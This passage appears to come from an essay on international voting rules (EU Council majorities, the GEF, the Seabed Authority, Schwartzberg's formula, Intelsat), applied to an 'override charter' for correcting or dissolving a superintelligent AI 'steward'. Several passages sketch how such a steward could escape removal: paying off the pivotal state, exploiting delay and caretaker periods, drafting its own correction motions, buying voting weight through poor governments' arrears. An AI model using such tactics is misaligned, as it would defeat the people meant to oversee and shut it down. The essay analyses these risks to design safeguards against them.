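Majority voting was due to cover more subjects from the start of 1966. In mid-1965 France stopped sending ministers to the Council in a dispute over this and over farm spending. Under the settlement of January 1966, known as the Luxembourg compromise, members would try to find a solution acceptable to all when very important national interests were at stake. France added that discussion must continue until they found one, but the other five did not agree. The treaty did not change, but for years governments seldom outvoted one another on anything that one of them called vital. In 1982, though, the others outvoted Britain when it tried to hold up a decision on farm prices.

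France gained this informal veto by staying away, and its voting weight under the treaty had little to do with it. A state that housed the steward's computers could make a similar threat even if the override charter gave it no formal veto.

In 1994, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Norway were preparing to join the EU, and the number of votes needed to block a measure in the Council was going to rise from 23 to 26. Britain and Spain wanted to keep it at 23. In the Ioannina compromise, named after the Greek city where they met, foreign ministers agreed that if a measure's opponents had at least 23 votes but too few to block it, the Council would delay its decision and keep negotiating for a reasonable time to bring the opposition below 23.

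By 2000 the EU expected to grow from 15 members to 27, and its leaders met at Nice to redistribute the votes. Germany, France, Britain and Italy received 29 each, Spain and Poland 27 each, and Malta, the smallest, 3. CVCE explains that with 27 members, a measure needed 255 of the 345 votes and a majority of the states, or two-thirds of the states if the Commission had not proposed it. Any government could also ask for a check that the states in favour had at least 62 per cent of the EU's population.

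Forethought notes that these weights came from negotiation, not from any objective measure. Germany had about 82 million people and France under 60 million, but they had held equal votes since 1958. Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, had told Jean Monnet, one of the community's founders, that he could not conceive of the community without "total parity". Spain's and Poland's combined share of voting power rose by about 3.5 percentage points. *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty* (Baldwin and Widgrén, 2004) calls their gains the "Aznar bonus", after the Spanish prime minister who negotiated them.

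Poland was not yet a member, but it benefited from the hard bargaining of Spain, which was about the same size. Latvia, Slovenia and Estonia, with one to two million people each, had no member of similar size to argue for them, so their shares of power fell especially sharply. States absent from the founding talks on a steward would run the same risk, and a formula would protect them better than a negotiated list of votes.

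### "The square root or death"

Governments began trying to replace the Nice rules before they had taken effect. In 2003 a convention drafting a European constitution proposed that a measure should need half the states and 60 per cent of the population. The Brussels summit that December broke down, mainly over votes in the Council, where Spain and Poland wanted to keep the voting weights they had won at Nice. Życzkowski and Słomczyński compared the Nice rules and the convention's proposal with their own square-root compromise for the 25 states that were members from 2004.

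| | Share of population | Banzhaf index, Nice | Banzhaf index, 2003 draft | Banzhaf index, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| France | 13.1% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Spain | 9.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Czech Republic | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Power to act | | 3.6% | 22.5% | 16.6% |

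Under the draft rule, the largest states gained from the population count and the smallest from the count of states, while those in between lost. Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg, acting together, would have had 31.2 per cent of the voting power instead of 14.9. Życzkowski and Słomczyński think this explains why those four fought so hard for the rule.

Poland would have decided more votes under the draft than under the Nice rules, even though its share of power was smaller. On a bell-curve approximation with the same populations, its vote would settle about 5 per cent of random motions under Nice and about 15 per cent under the draft, because the Council would no longer reject nearly all of them. Its power to initiate would have risen from about 2.5 to 10 per cent, but its ability to block would have fallen. Poland could have stopped about two-thirds of the motions that passed under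 Nice and about one-third under the draft. A government therefore had good reason to prefer Nice if it mainly feared being outvoted, and the draft if it wanted the EU to act.

In June 2004 governments agreed on higher thresholds, 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of the population, after a new Spanish prime minister had accepted the principle. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, and in 2007 governments moved the voting rule into the Treaty of Lisbon. Poland then campaigned for the square-root rule under the slogan "the square root or death". The Czech government gave it some support, and the other governments opposed it. Compared with the 2003 draft, the square-root rule would have raised Poland's share of power by only 0.3 points but cut Germany's by 3 points, on the figures in the table.

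Poland settled for a delay. At its request, the double majority took effect only on 1 November 2014, according to europa.ba, the site of the EU's delegation in Bosnia and Herzegovina. According to CVCE, any member could still insist on a vote under the Nice weights until 31 March 2017. The treaty's signatories also revived the Ioannina compromise in a declaration. Since April 2017, opponents with 55 per cent of the states or population needed to block a measure have been able to make the Council keep negotiating for a reasonable time. With 27 members, that means eight states, or states with a little over 19 per cent of the population.

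Other states could offer the same kind of transition to a state that expected to lose influence under an override charter. This would be a smaller concession than a permanent veto. A delay clause is more dangerous, since a failing steward could use the extra weeks.

### The present rule

The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* sets out the rule that governments use for about 80 per cent of EU legislation. When a proposal comes from the Commission or from the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy, at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. When a proposal comes from anywhere else, the threshold rises to at least 72 per cent of states (20 of 27), with the same population requirement. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

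Requiring a majority of states keeps a few large countries from making law for everyone. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland together have about 66 per cent of the population and could pass any measure if only population counted. The population requirement keeps the 15 smallest members, which have only about 14 per cent of the EU's people, from passing laws on their own.

At least four states must vote against a measure, or abstain, to block it. If only three do, it passes, even if the other 24 have less than 65 per cent of the population. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that this rule stops a very small number of the most populous states from preventing a decision. Without it, Germany and any two of the next four largest states could block any measure by population alone.

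Most researchers leave the clause out because it rarely matters in theory. *Brexit* (2018) found that only 19 of about 134 million possible coalitions among the 27 remaining members would win solely because of it, and *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) ignores it, as is standard practice. But all 19 are coalitions of 24 states against three, and near-unanimity is common in real votes. If nearly every government had lost confidence in a steward, a clause like this would stop two or three powerful governments from keeping it in place.

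The 72 per cent rule gives extra protection when nobody outside the governments has vetted the proposal. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) does not repeat the four-state minimum for this rule, so on a literal reading three large states could still block such a proposal. For votes in which only some members take part, the same article defines a blocking minority as the smallest number of states that together have more than 35 per cent of the participants' population, plus one. An override body whose membership might change could use that wording instead of a fixed number of states.

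Governments also added a requirement for "at least fifteen" states, which appears in the treaty text in Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*. This would have raised the minimum from 14 states to 15 in a union of 25 members, but it has no effect with 27, because 55 per cent of 27 is 14.85 and so already requires 15 states.

The 55 per cent rule counts abstentions as votes against, which favours whatever is already in place. When a decision needs unanimity, the treaty lets a government abstain without blocking it. In a vote on a steward, some governments might be afraid to vote openly either way. Their abstentions would protect the steward under the 55 per cent rule, but would not block a dissolution under the unanimity rule.

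### Estimates of the power to act

The official aims of the change included easier decisions and "one citizen - one vote", according to *New method of calculating a qualified majority* by Destatis, Germany's statistical office. Baldwin and Widgrén calculated the Council's power to act at each stage of its growth. *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences* (Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski, 2018) does the same for the 28 members the EU had before Britain left. Both calculations assume that every state votes by an independent coin toss.

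| Members | Rule | Power to act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1958 weights | 21.9% | Baldwin and Widgrén |
| 9 | 1973 weights | 14.7% | Baldwin and Widgrén |
| 12 | Weights before Nice | 9.8% | Baldwin and Widgrén |
| 15 | Weights before Nice | 7.8% | Baldwin and Widgrén |
| 27 | Nice | 2.1% | Baldwin and Widgrén |
| 27 | 55% of states, 65% of people | 12.9% | Baldwin and Widgrén |
| 28 | Nice | 1.9% | Hosli and colleagues |
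| 28 | 55% of states, 65% of people | 13.9% | Hosli and colleagues |

The threshold stayed at about 71 per cent of the votes from 1958 until Nice, but the power to act fell by almost two-thirds because the yes share of random votes tends to be closer to half in a larger body. The Nice reform lowered it further. *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma*, published by the Brussels research institute CEPS, estimates that with 27 members a random measure would have passed 2.1 per cent of the time under Nice, compared with 2.5 per cent if governments had simply extended the old weights. Felsenthal and Machover had concluded in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting* that the Nice rules for 27 members had "extremely undesirable features".

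Hosli and colleagues, however, cite studies finding that the pace of EU decisions did not fall much even after ten states joined in 2004. They explain this by noting that real governments mostly vote yes. Before 2004, ministers supported proposals in formal votes about 98 per cent of the time. The table below gives the chance that a measure passes in a Council of 28 for different probabilities that each state votes yes, still assuming that states vote independently.

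| Chance that each state votes yes | Passes under Nice | Passes under the present rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 60% | 11% | 37% |
| 70% | 38% | 65% |
| 80% | 76% | 88% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The difference is seven-fold at the top of the table but almost disappears by the bottom. Under the model of shared alarm, these figures average about 28 per cent for Nice and 36 per cent for the present rule. Hosli and colleagues also grouped the governments into five blocs by the party family of their prime ministers and let the votes within each bloc move together. With yes and no equally likely, this raised the chance of passing by 14 percentage points under Nice and 9 under the present rule.

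The choice between a Nice-like and a Lisbon-like rule would therefore matter most in an override vote when governments were divided about the steward, and hardly at all when 90 per cent of them were alarmed. Division is the more worrying case, because governments would probably disagree about a steward that was failing slowly or only in some countries.

Baldwin and Widgrén estimate that moving from Nice to the present rule raised Germany's Banzhaf index by 3.3 percentage points and lowered Spain's and Poland's by about 2 points each. States of around 10 million people lost about 1 point each, and the smallest gained about half a point. After decades of formal equality with France, Germany ended up with about a third more power. Neither rule gives citizens the equal influence that Penrose wanted, and *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) describes both as far from the square-root distribution.

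Power also shifts when a member leaves, and the remaining members do not gain in proportion to their size. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) reports that, on the population count alone, Britain's departure raises Poland's Banzhaf index by 31 per cent and Germany's and France's by about 15 per cent. Founders of an override body would want to run this calculation for each large state, since any of them might leave.

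### Two recent votes

On 9 January 2026 the Council approved the signing of a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against, and Belgium abstained, which had the same effect. The 21 states in favour easily met the 55 per cent requirement. The other six had about 31 per cent of the population and needed more than 35 per cent to block it. Italy, with about 13 per cent, had asked for a delay in December and then voted yes after the Commission promised more support for farmers. If Italy had voted no, the agreement would have failed even though 20 of 27 governments supported it.

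One state near the middle therefore decided the result and was paid for it. A steward facing an override vote under a double majority would know which state held that position, and might be able to offer it far more than farm support.

EU states froze roughly €210 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, under sanctions that they had to renew unanimously every six months. Any one government could have released the money by refusing to renew them. On 12 December 2025 the Council used a treaty article on economic difficulties, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen without a vote every six months. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, but with about 3 per cent of the EU's population between them they could not block the decision.

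The change reversed the default, because the reserves now stay frozen until the Council decides otherwise. The same manoeuvre could defeat an override charter. Suppose the steward's mandate ended every five years unless nearly all states renewed it, but an emergency clause let a smaller majority take "necessary measures". The steward's supporters could use that clause to extend the mandate indefinitely. The charter would have to state which rule determines whether the steward continues, and give someone other than the steward the authority to settle disputes about it.

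### What an override body could borrow

The basic double majority could easily be adapted to a global vote, because it needs only a list of states and a count of people. The EU's rules for deciding what to vote on are much less suitable. Ministers normally vote on texts written by the Commission. Under the 1957 treaty, the Council could accept such a text by qualified majority but could change it only if every member agreed, while the Commission could revise it at any time before the vote.

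This would give whoever proposes a correction a lot of influence. Suppose the steward uses 60 per cent of the world's computing power. A third of the states, with a third of the people, want to cap it at 50 per cent, another third at 30 and the last third at 10, and each state votes for whichever option is closer to its preference. A proposal for a cap of 55 would pass unanimously, because every state prefers it to 60. A proposal for a cap of 10 would also pass, with two-thirds of the states and of the people. If 55 were proposed, the states that wanted 30 could not amend it to 30, because those that wanted 50 would refuse.

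Whoever writes the motion can therefore choose almost any result between 10 and 59. If the steward drafted the corrections to itself, it would propose 59. Baldwin and Widgrén note that the Commission's monopoly on proposals gives it more power when majorities are easier to find, so a charter that lowered the threshold would give whoever drafts the motions even more power. If an override body copied the 72 per cent rule and put the steward in the Commission's place, every motion that the steward had not proposed would also have to meet the higher threshold. It would be safer to let any group of, say, ten states propose a correction, and to put rival versions to the vote together.

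The EEC treaty gave the power to remove the executive to the Assembly, which later became the European Parliament, rather than to the Council. The Assembly could dismiss the whole Commission by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that these were also a majority of all its members. Members had to wait three days before voting, and the ballot was open. The dismissed commissioners handled current business until governments appointed their successors. Requiring both majorities would work well in a vote to dissolve a steward, because a small attendance could not carry it. A caretaker period would be a serious risk if the steward objected to its dismissal, but states would need one if nobody else could yet run the power grid.

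The Council's habit of consensus would be harder to reproduce. In 2008 it adopted 128 of its 147 decisions unanimously. Ministers meet constantly on many subjects, so a government that gives way on fishing can expect help on something else, and an outvoted minority rarely resists for long. States would seldom vote on the steward, perhaps only once, and would have less to trade. Waiting for everyone to agree would also favour the steward whenever it stayed in place by default. In some fields the EU avoids that problem by reversing the vote, so that a Commission proposal stands unless a qualified majority rejects it.

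EU members also share courts whose rulings they generally obey, yet they still refuse to let a majority decide the subjects that matter most to them. According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*, matters that members consider sensitive require unanimity, including most of foreign and security policy. Control over a superintelligent steward is at least as sensitive, so a global vote would require states with much less history of cooperation to accept majority rule on a question that EU governments would probably have kept for unanimity.

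## Several majorities at once for the whole world

The EU's double majority counts states and people. When governments have combined counts on a world scale, they have usually had to add money or control of resources, because the countries that would pay for a body, or could do without it, have wanted a count that favors them.

### Donors and recipients

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects on climate, wildlife and pollution, mostly in developing countries. According to the preamble to its *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, the GEF began as a pilot programme inside the World Bank, and its participants agreed in April 1992 to restructure it. Donors wanted countries that gave more money to have more votes, as in the World Bank and the IMF. Developing countries wanted one vote per country, as in the UN, and distrusted a fund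 run by the World Bank, where donors held most of the votes. Talks in Cartagena broke down in December 1993, and governments reached a deal in Geneva the following March.

The deal gave each side its own way of counting votes. The Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) has 32 members, of whom 16 represent developing countries, 14 developed countries, and 2 the countries of central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a motion needs the support of 60 per cent of participating countries, and its supporters must also have made 60 per cent of all contributions. Most Council members speak for a group of countries, and they can cast each country's vote separately.

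In the GEF, which has 186 participants, any 75 countries can block a motion. Donors can also block one if together they have given more than 40 per cent of the money, a share no donor has reached alone. Each side therefore has a veto as a group. MIGA, the World Bank's insurance agency, gets a similar result by giving rich and poor countries equal total votes, but someone must then decide which countries are rich. The GEF doesn't need such a list, because a country that gives more gains weight in the count of contributions.

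Changing the GEF's rules takes more than 60 per cent. Under the draft decision in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the Assembly, in which all participants sit, approves new text by consensus before it goes to the agencies that run the projects. Even so, according to the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2025), five of the first seven Assemblies amended it. Consensus is probably easier to reach in a fund that hands out grants than it would be in a vote to correct or dissolve a superintelligent AI.

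An override body could copy the GEF's thresholds, but its founders would have to decide what counts as a contribution. They could use each country's share of the UN's regular budget. For 2025 to 2027, the United States is due to pay 22 per cent and China 20.004 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. Together they pay 42 per cent, so under the GEF's rule no motion could pass if both opposed it.

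### Chambers for different interests

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The Convention treats the minerals there as the common heritage of mankind. The United States refused to sign because it objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of mining technology, and a Council in which it had no assured seat and could easily be outvoted.

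In 1994 an agreement rewrote the mining rules to meet these objections. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfers. It also reserved a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which meant the United States, though the text does not name it.

The agreement divides most of the Council's 36 members into chambers. One chamber has four large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, another has four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, and a third has four countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. The developing countries in the other seats form a fourth chamber, and some of them are chosen to represent interests such as those of landlocked or island states. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Rules for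 sharing out the proceeds of mining need consensus.

Three governments can therefore block a decision if they belong to the same chamber of four. Forethought describes the rule differently, as requiring every chamber to vote in favour. If the four members of a chamber vote by coin toss, at least three vote no in 5 cases out of 16, so the chamber lets the motion through in the other 11. All three small chambers let it through about 32 per cent of the time. If each chamber needed a majority in favour, the chance would fall from 11/16 to 5/16 for each chamber, and to about 3 per cent for all three. A two-two split would then block the motion, whereas under the actual rule the motion passes the chamber. States afraid to take sides over a steward might well abstain, so an override charter with chambers would need to specify which version applies.

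The United States did not join after the 1994 changes. Forethought tentatively suggests that this was because the Authority refused weighted votes. But the Clinton administration signed the agreement in July 1994, once the United States had a guaranteed seat and the chambers, and the Senate has not consented since. So a voting rule that satisfies a government's negotiators may not be enough to secure its membership.

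That absence has caused problems for the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. The Authority's Secretary-General objected that no state may authorise such mining on its own, and in July the Council asked its legal and technical commission to investigate whether companies with Authority contracts were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 the American regulator began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in one step. None of the Council's chambers can block an American permit. Similarly, a state that stayed outside an override charter could keep running the steward, or a copy of it, after everyone else had voted to dissolve it.

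### Hudson's binding triad

One of the more ambitious proposals, never adopted, came from Richard Hudson, a journalist who covered the UN for twenty years and wanted the General Assembly to make binding decisions. *Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) reviews a film in which he made his case. A resolution would bind all members if it won two-thirds of the states, two-thirds when each state's vote counted in proportion to its population, and two-thirds when it counted in proportion to what the state paid towards the UN. Hudson tried the scheme out in three weekend sessions with real diplomats. Under it, the Assembly could not decide on any country's internal affairs or have armed forces, and the World Court would settle doubtful cases. A vote on an AI steward that ran national power grids would be a doubtful case, since the steward's supporters could call the vote interference in internal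 affairs.

The Foreign Service Journal (2006) cites the triad in arguing for changing the Assembly's rule of "one nation, one vote and no power". Hudson offered small states real power in return for giving populous states and rich states a check on it.

Under the triad, the 65 least populous states could block a motion on the count of states, India and China together could block it on population, and the United States and China together could block it on contributions. China would need only one partner, either India or the United States.

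The economists Dervis and Ocampo (2022) propose a version without a financial criterion, in which two-thirds of countries with two-thirds of the world's population could overturn a veto in the Security Council. None of the five permanent members could then sustain a veto alone, but India and China could together, because they have more than a third of the world's population. Dervis and Ocampo expect Russia, and probably China, to veto the proposal.

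### Schwartzberg's average

Joseph Schwartzberg, a geographer, thought that the triad left too much power with tiny states. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, combines the same three quantities in a single weight:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is a country's percentage of the population of all UN members, C is its percentage of payments to the UN's regular budget, and M is its percentage of the membership, which is 1/193, or 0.52 per cent, for every state. The table uses Worldometer's populations and the current budget shares, and assumes that every country pays in full. Tuvalu pays the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

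| | P | C | M | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0.52% | 8.9% |
| China | 17.0% | 20.0% | 0.52% | 12.5% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

The American figure, for example, is (4.2 + 22.0 + 0.52) / 3. The United States would have about fifty times Tuvalu's weight, compared with about 37,000 times if votes were proportional to population.

On data from around 2003, Schwartzberg gave the United States 9.1 per cent of the vote and China 7.7 per cent, when China paid 1.5 per cent of the UN budget. Using figures for 2009, Schwartzberg (2015), in *Transforming the United Nations System*, put China at 9.6 per cent. China has since overtaken the United States under the formula without any renegotiation, whereas in the IMF it still has fewer votes than Japan. Automatic updating is the formula's best feature for an override body that might last for decades,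 but it might also be a reason for the United States to refuse the formula.

The formula counts only paid contributions. According to the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN, the United States paid nothing to the regular budget in 2025. If contributions were counted over three years, one missed year would cut the American weight from 8.9 to about 6.8 per cent, and three missed years would cut it to 1.6. Schwartzberg intended this as an incentive to pay, but in an override vote it would mean that a country could lose some of its say over the steward because of a dispute about dues. Anyone who quietly paid a poor government's arrears could also raise that government's weight a little, and the steward might be able to afford to do this for many governments.

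Averaging, unlike the triad, lets strength in one quantity make up for weakness in another. The 65 least populous states have a third of the votes in the Assembly but would have only about 12 per cent under the formula, too few to block anything alone. In 2003 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, had 68.6 per cent of the Assembly's votes, and the mostly wealthy members of the OECD had 15.7. The formula would have cut the Group of 77's share to 51.6 per cent and raised the OECD's to 40.7, so either could have blocked a two-thirds motion but neither could have passed one alone.

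Because Schwartzberg did not trust the average alone, he proposed that a binding decision should need two-thirds of the weighted votes cast and the support of states with a majority of the population of those voting. Of the 191 members at the time, 158 would have lost voting weight. He thought they should accept because they would have 38 per cent of the votes in an Assembly with real powers, instead of 83 per cent in one without them. Those states had about a fifth of the world's people and paid 8 per cent of the budget, but with 38 per cent of the votes they could together block a two-thirds motion.

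He expected the formula to change. After fifteen years or so the Assembly might adopt (2P + 2C + M) / 5, and later (3P + 2C + M) / 6, as more countries became democracies. On today's figures the second formula would give China 15.3 per cent, the United States 9.5 and Tuvalu 0.09. Although the aim is to favour population, the United States would end up with slightly more weight than it started with, because the membership term shrinks. Small states would lose weight, so they would have reason to resist the change.

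WFM Canada reports that in 2017 Schwartzberg proposed a new version of his scheme to avoid amending the UN Charter. Binding resolutions would first need the Assembly's existing two-thirds majority of states, then the support of states with about half the world's population, and finally a weighted vote under his formula. This version restored the count of states, which he had criticised in Hudson's scheme. He accepted that small states would keep their power to block resolutions, since without it they would have little reason to agree.

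### What another count costs

Each additional majority that a motion must win protects the group that is strong in that count and makes the motion harder to pass. In Forethought's summary, the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe a trade-off between decision costs, which rise as more states must agree, and exploitation costs, which fall because fewer states can be outvoted.

Suppose that a motion to dissolve the steward has an even chance on each count and that the counts have nothing to do with one another. One count passes it half the time, two counts a quarter of the time and three counts an eighth. But real counts overlap. When a state switches to yes, it adds to the number of states, the population and the contributions in favour, all at once. If r is the correlation between two counts, running from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always move together, the chance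 that both pass is about

1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

This gives a quarter when r is 0 and a half when r is 1. If each of 193 states votes by coin toss, the correlation between the count of states and the count of people is only about 0.27, because India and China dominate the count of people but hardly affect the count of states. The correlation between people and contributions is higher, about 0.6, mainly because China is large in both. The table shows approximate results when every count requires a simple majority, and its last column uses the model of shared alarm.

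| Majorities needed | Unrelated counts | Coin tosses | Shared alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| States and people | 25% | 29% | 45% |
| States, people and contributions | 12.5% | 21% | 41% |

Under shared alarm, when four states in five want the steward gone, adding the third count lowers the chance that the vote passes by only about 4 points, because a majority on one count nearly always comes with a majority on the others. The extra counts matter when opinion is close to even, or when China and India, or China and the United States, disagree with the rest.

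Raising thresholds makes motions much harder to pass than adding counts does. Only about one random motion in two million would pass under Hudson's triad, which requires two-thirds on all three counts, mostly because of the count of states. Under shared alarm, about 26 per cent of motions would pass under the triad, compared with 41 per cent if the same three counts required simple majorities. Founders who wanted to reassure several groups could therefore block fewer motions by giving each group a count than by raising the threshold on a single count.

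Several majorities are easier to reach together when states see the steward in roughly the same way, but the steward could change that. If it sent most of its benefits to the rich countries that supply its money, the count of contributions would favour keeping it whenever the count of states favoured removal. The correlation between the two counts would turn negative, and a motion could pass both less often than if they were unrelated. If each count passed only when the other failed, no motion could pass. Even an unpopular steward could survive an override vote with only one count on its side, and it could choose the count that was easiest to win. The 65 smallest states would be much easier to win over than India and China.

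Averaging guards against this better, because a group that the steward has won over has only its share of a single total. For the same reason, it protects each group less. Under Schwartzberg's formula, small states could all oppose a dissolution and still lose.

### Which groups would ask for a count

Populous states would ask for a count of people and small states for a count of states. Both have a good case, and the EU has shown that the two counts can work together. If a motion needed a simple majority of each, blocking it would take at least 97 states or states with half of humanity. The 97 smallest states have more than three times as many people as the 65 smallest, which could block a motion that needed two-thirds of states.

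The states that housed the steward's computers or paid for it would want a third count, and they would have the most bargaining power. Like a Security Council veto, that count would give blocking power to governments that might be the slowest to admit that the steward had failed. Seabed-style chambers would be especially risky for a vote on dissolution, because three host governments could block it. Weighting votes by contribution would be little better. On UN budget shares, the United States, China, Japan and Germany pay more than half and could together block even a simple majority.

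It might be safer to count the hosts' votes separately on corrections but not on dissolution, because their objections to a correction could reveal harm it would cause. For example, a host chamber could block a cap on computing power that would cut off its hospitals. Hosts might refuse to join without a veto on dissolution. The seabed agreement suggests that giving them one would not guarantee their membership either, though one case from a different field is weak evidence.

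Countries that stood to lose from the steward might have a better claim to a chamber than the hosts. The Seabed Authority has a chamber for countries that export minerals mined on land, whose earnings would fall if seabed mining expanded. The equivalent for a steward might be countries whose industries it had displaced. But a chamber can only block, so theirs would do them little good in a vote on dissolution, where they would be the ones trying to act. They would need the power to initiate, in Coleman's sense, which an extra count never adds.

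If the steward's mandate expired unless states renewed it, a chamber could end it by withholding support. The displaced countries could use their chamber to dismiss a steward that had ruined them, while the hosts could use theirs only to shut down a system they already controlled. Founders who expected renewal votes could more safely give the hosts a separate count, but would have to worry more about a small group ending a sound steward's mandate to win a concession.

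Schwartzberg also proposed a world parliamentary assembly, at first only advisory, because he believed a legislature should represent people as well as governments. Its vote could serve as another count in an override. This count would probably be less closely tied to the others, because the assembly's members would not follow their governments' instructions. It would therefore add more protection than a count weighted by contributions or national income, which largely duplicates the votes of the biggest governments, but it would also block more motions.

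## Votes by investment: Intelsat and the AGI projects modelled on it

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their share of its costs. Payment has less influence in the GEF, where it determines only one of two vote counts, and in Schwartzberg's formula, where it is one of three terms. Forethought has since used Intelsat as the model for an international project to build AGI, one of the few designs for an AI body that specifies vote shares.

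### The satellite bargain of 1964

In August 1962 the US Congress passed a law creating COMSAT, a private company that would work with other countries on a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone. It wanted partners because it was behind in the space race and hoped that a network reaching poor countries would win them away from the Soviet Union. The network also needed ground stations in other countries.

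Within a month, American officials had decided to keep the UN and the developing countries out of the negotiations, because they expected those countries to demand one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would stall. The western European governments negotiated as a bloc, so the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties opened an interim agreement for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the American law.

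Votes followed each country's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American total because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. As with Mikesell's formula for the IMF, the choice of what to measure strongly influenced the result. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0 per cent, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, and smaller shares to fourteen others. Each country's share of the costs matched its share of the votes, so the United States owed $122 million of an estimated $200 million.

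Ordinary business needed only a majority of the votes cast. The United States could therefore decide it alone, and the other members had no voting power, like Luxembourg in the early EEC. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. In 1964 that meant 73.5 votes, so the United States needed partners with 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes. Britain and France together had enough. Blocking the United States took more than 26.5 votes, which meant nearly all of western Europe acting together.

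At first, an important decision needed the United States plus 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so some European support was also necessary. But if 60 days passed without agreement on the satellites for global coverage, or on certain early budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5 fell to 8.5, and the United States could go ahead with those three partners and no Europeans. Britain's 8.4 votes were 0.1 too few to meet even the lower requirement alone. For a meeting, the members present had to have at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member, so the committee could meet after a European walkout but never without the United States.

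These conditions would rarely have stopped a measure the United States supported. If the United States voted yes and every other member tossed a coin, an important measure would pass about 84 per cent of the time, or about 95 per cent once the margin had fallen. In practice, according to Forethought, members took most decisions unanimously.

The rules for new members protected the American majority. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes in total, and every founder's share shrank by the same proportion. The American share could fall no lower than 83 per cent of 61 per cent, or 50.6 per cent (Forethought puts the floor at 50.5). Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like an error, because full dilution would then have taken it below half.

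Europe had less protection. The margin of 12.5 stayed the same as members joined, so the United States could get the votes it needed from newcomers. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they could supply the whole margin together with Canada, Japan and Australia, and Europe would lose its collective veto.

Small members could still block changes to the rules. Amending the financial agreement required the committee's recommendation and then the approval of two-thirds of the signatories, with each counted equally. The seven smallest of the original nineteen, which together held 2.5 per cent of the weighted votes, could therefore block an amendment.

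### Why Europe accepted

The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they saw that their technology was too far behind and settled for the best terms they could get. They gained free use of inventions from the jointly funded work, the right to own their ground stations, and contracts roughly in proportion to their shares wherever their firms matched others on price and quality. Above all, the interim agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could hope for better terms later. The United States cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and accepted less influence later in exchange for control over them.

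The 1964 text aimed for a permanent agreement by 1 January 1970 but kept the interim one in force until a permanent one replaced it. The United States therefore lost nothing by delay, and according to Forethought its negotiators had wanted to prolong the interim period as long as possible. Talks opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. The United States could no longer win a simple-majority vote by itself, though it could block anything that needed more than 60 per cent. The agreements also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

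The United States thus gave up its majority in Intelsat within nine years, whereas it has kept its veto in the IMF since the fund began. The written commitment to renegotiate helped, and so did the expectation that other countries would catch up. A steward could reverse that expectation, because the country that houses it might be far stronger after five years than at the founding. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI were growing. Allies who accepted a poor share in the hope of a better one later would then have less bargaining power when the talks came. They could protect themselves by writing into the charter which formula takes effect if the talks fail, so that the leading state would lose something by delaying.

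Governments gave up control of the satellites in 2001, when Intelsat became a private company. ITSO, the intergovernmental organisation that remained, monitors whether the company meets its public service obligations. The founders of an override body would need to rule out a similar sale, because it would leave states able to monitor the steward but not to vote on it.

### The vote shares of an "Intelsat for AGI"

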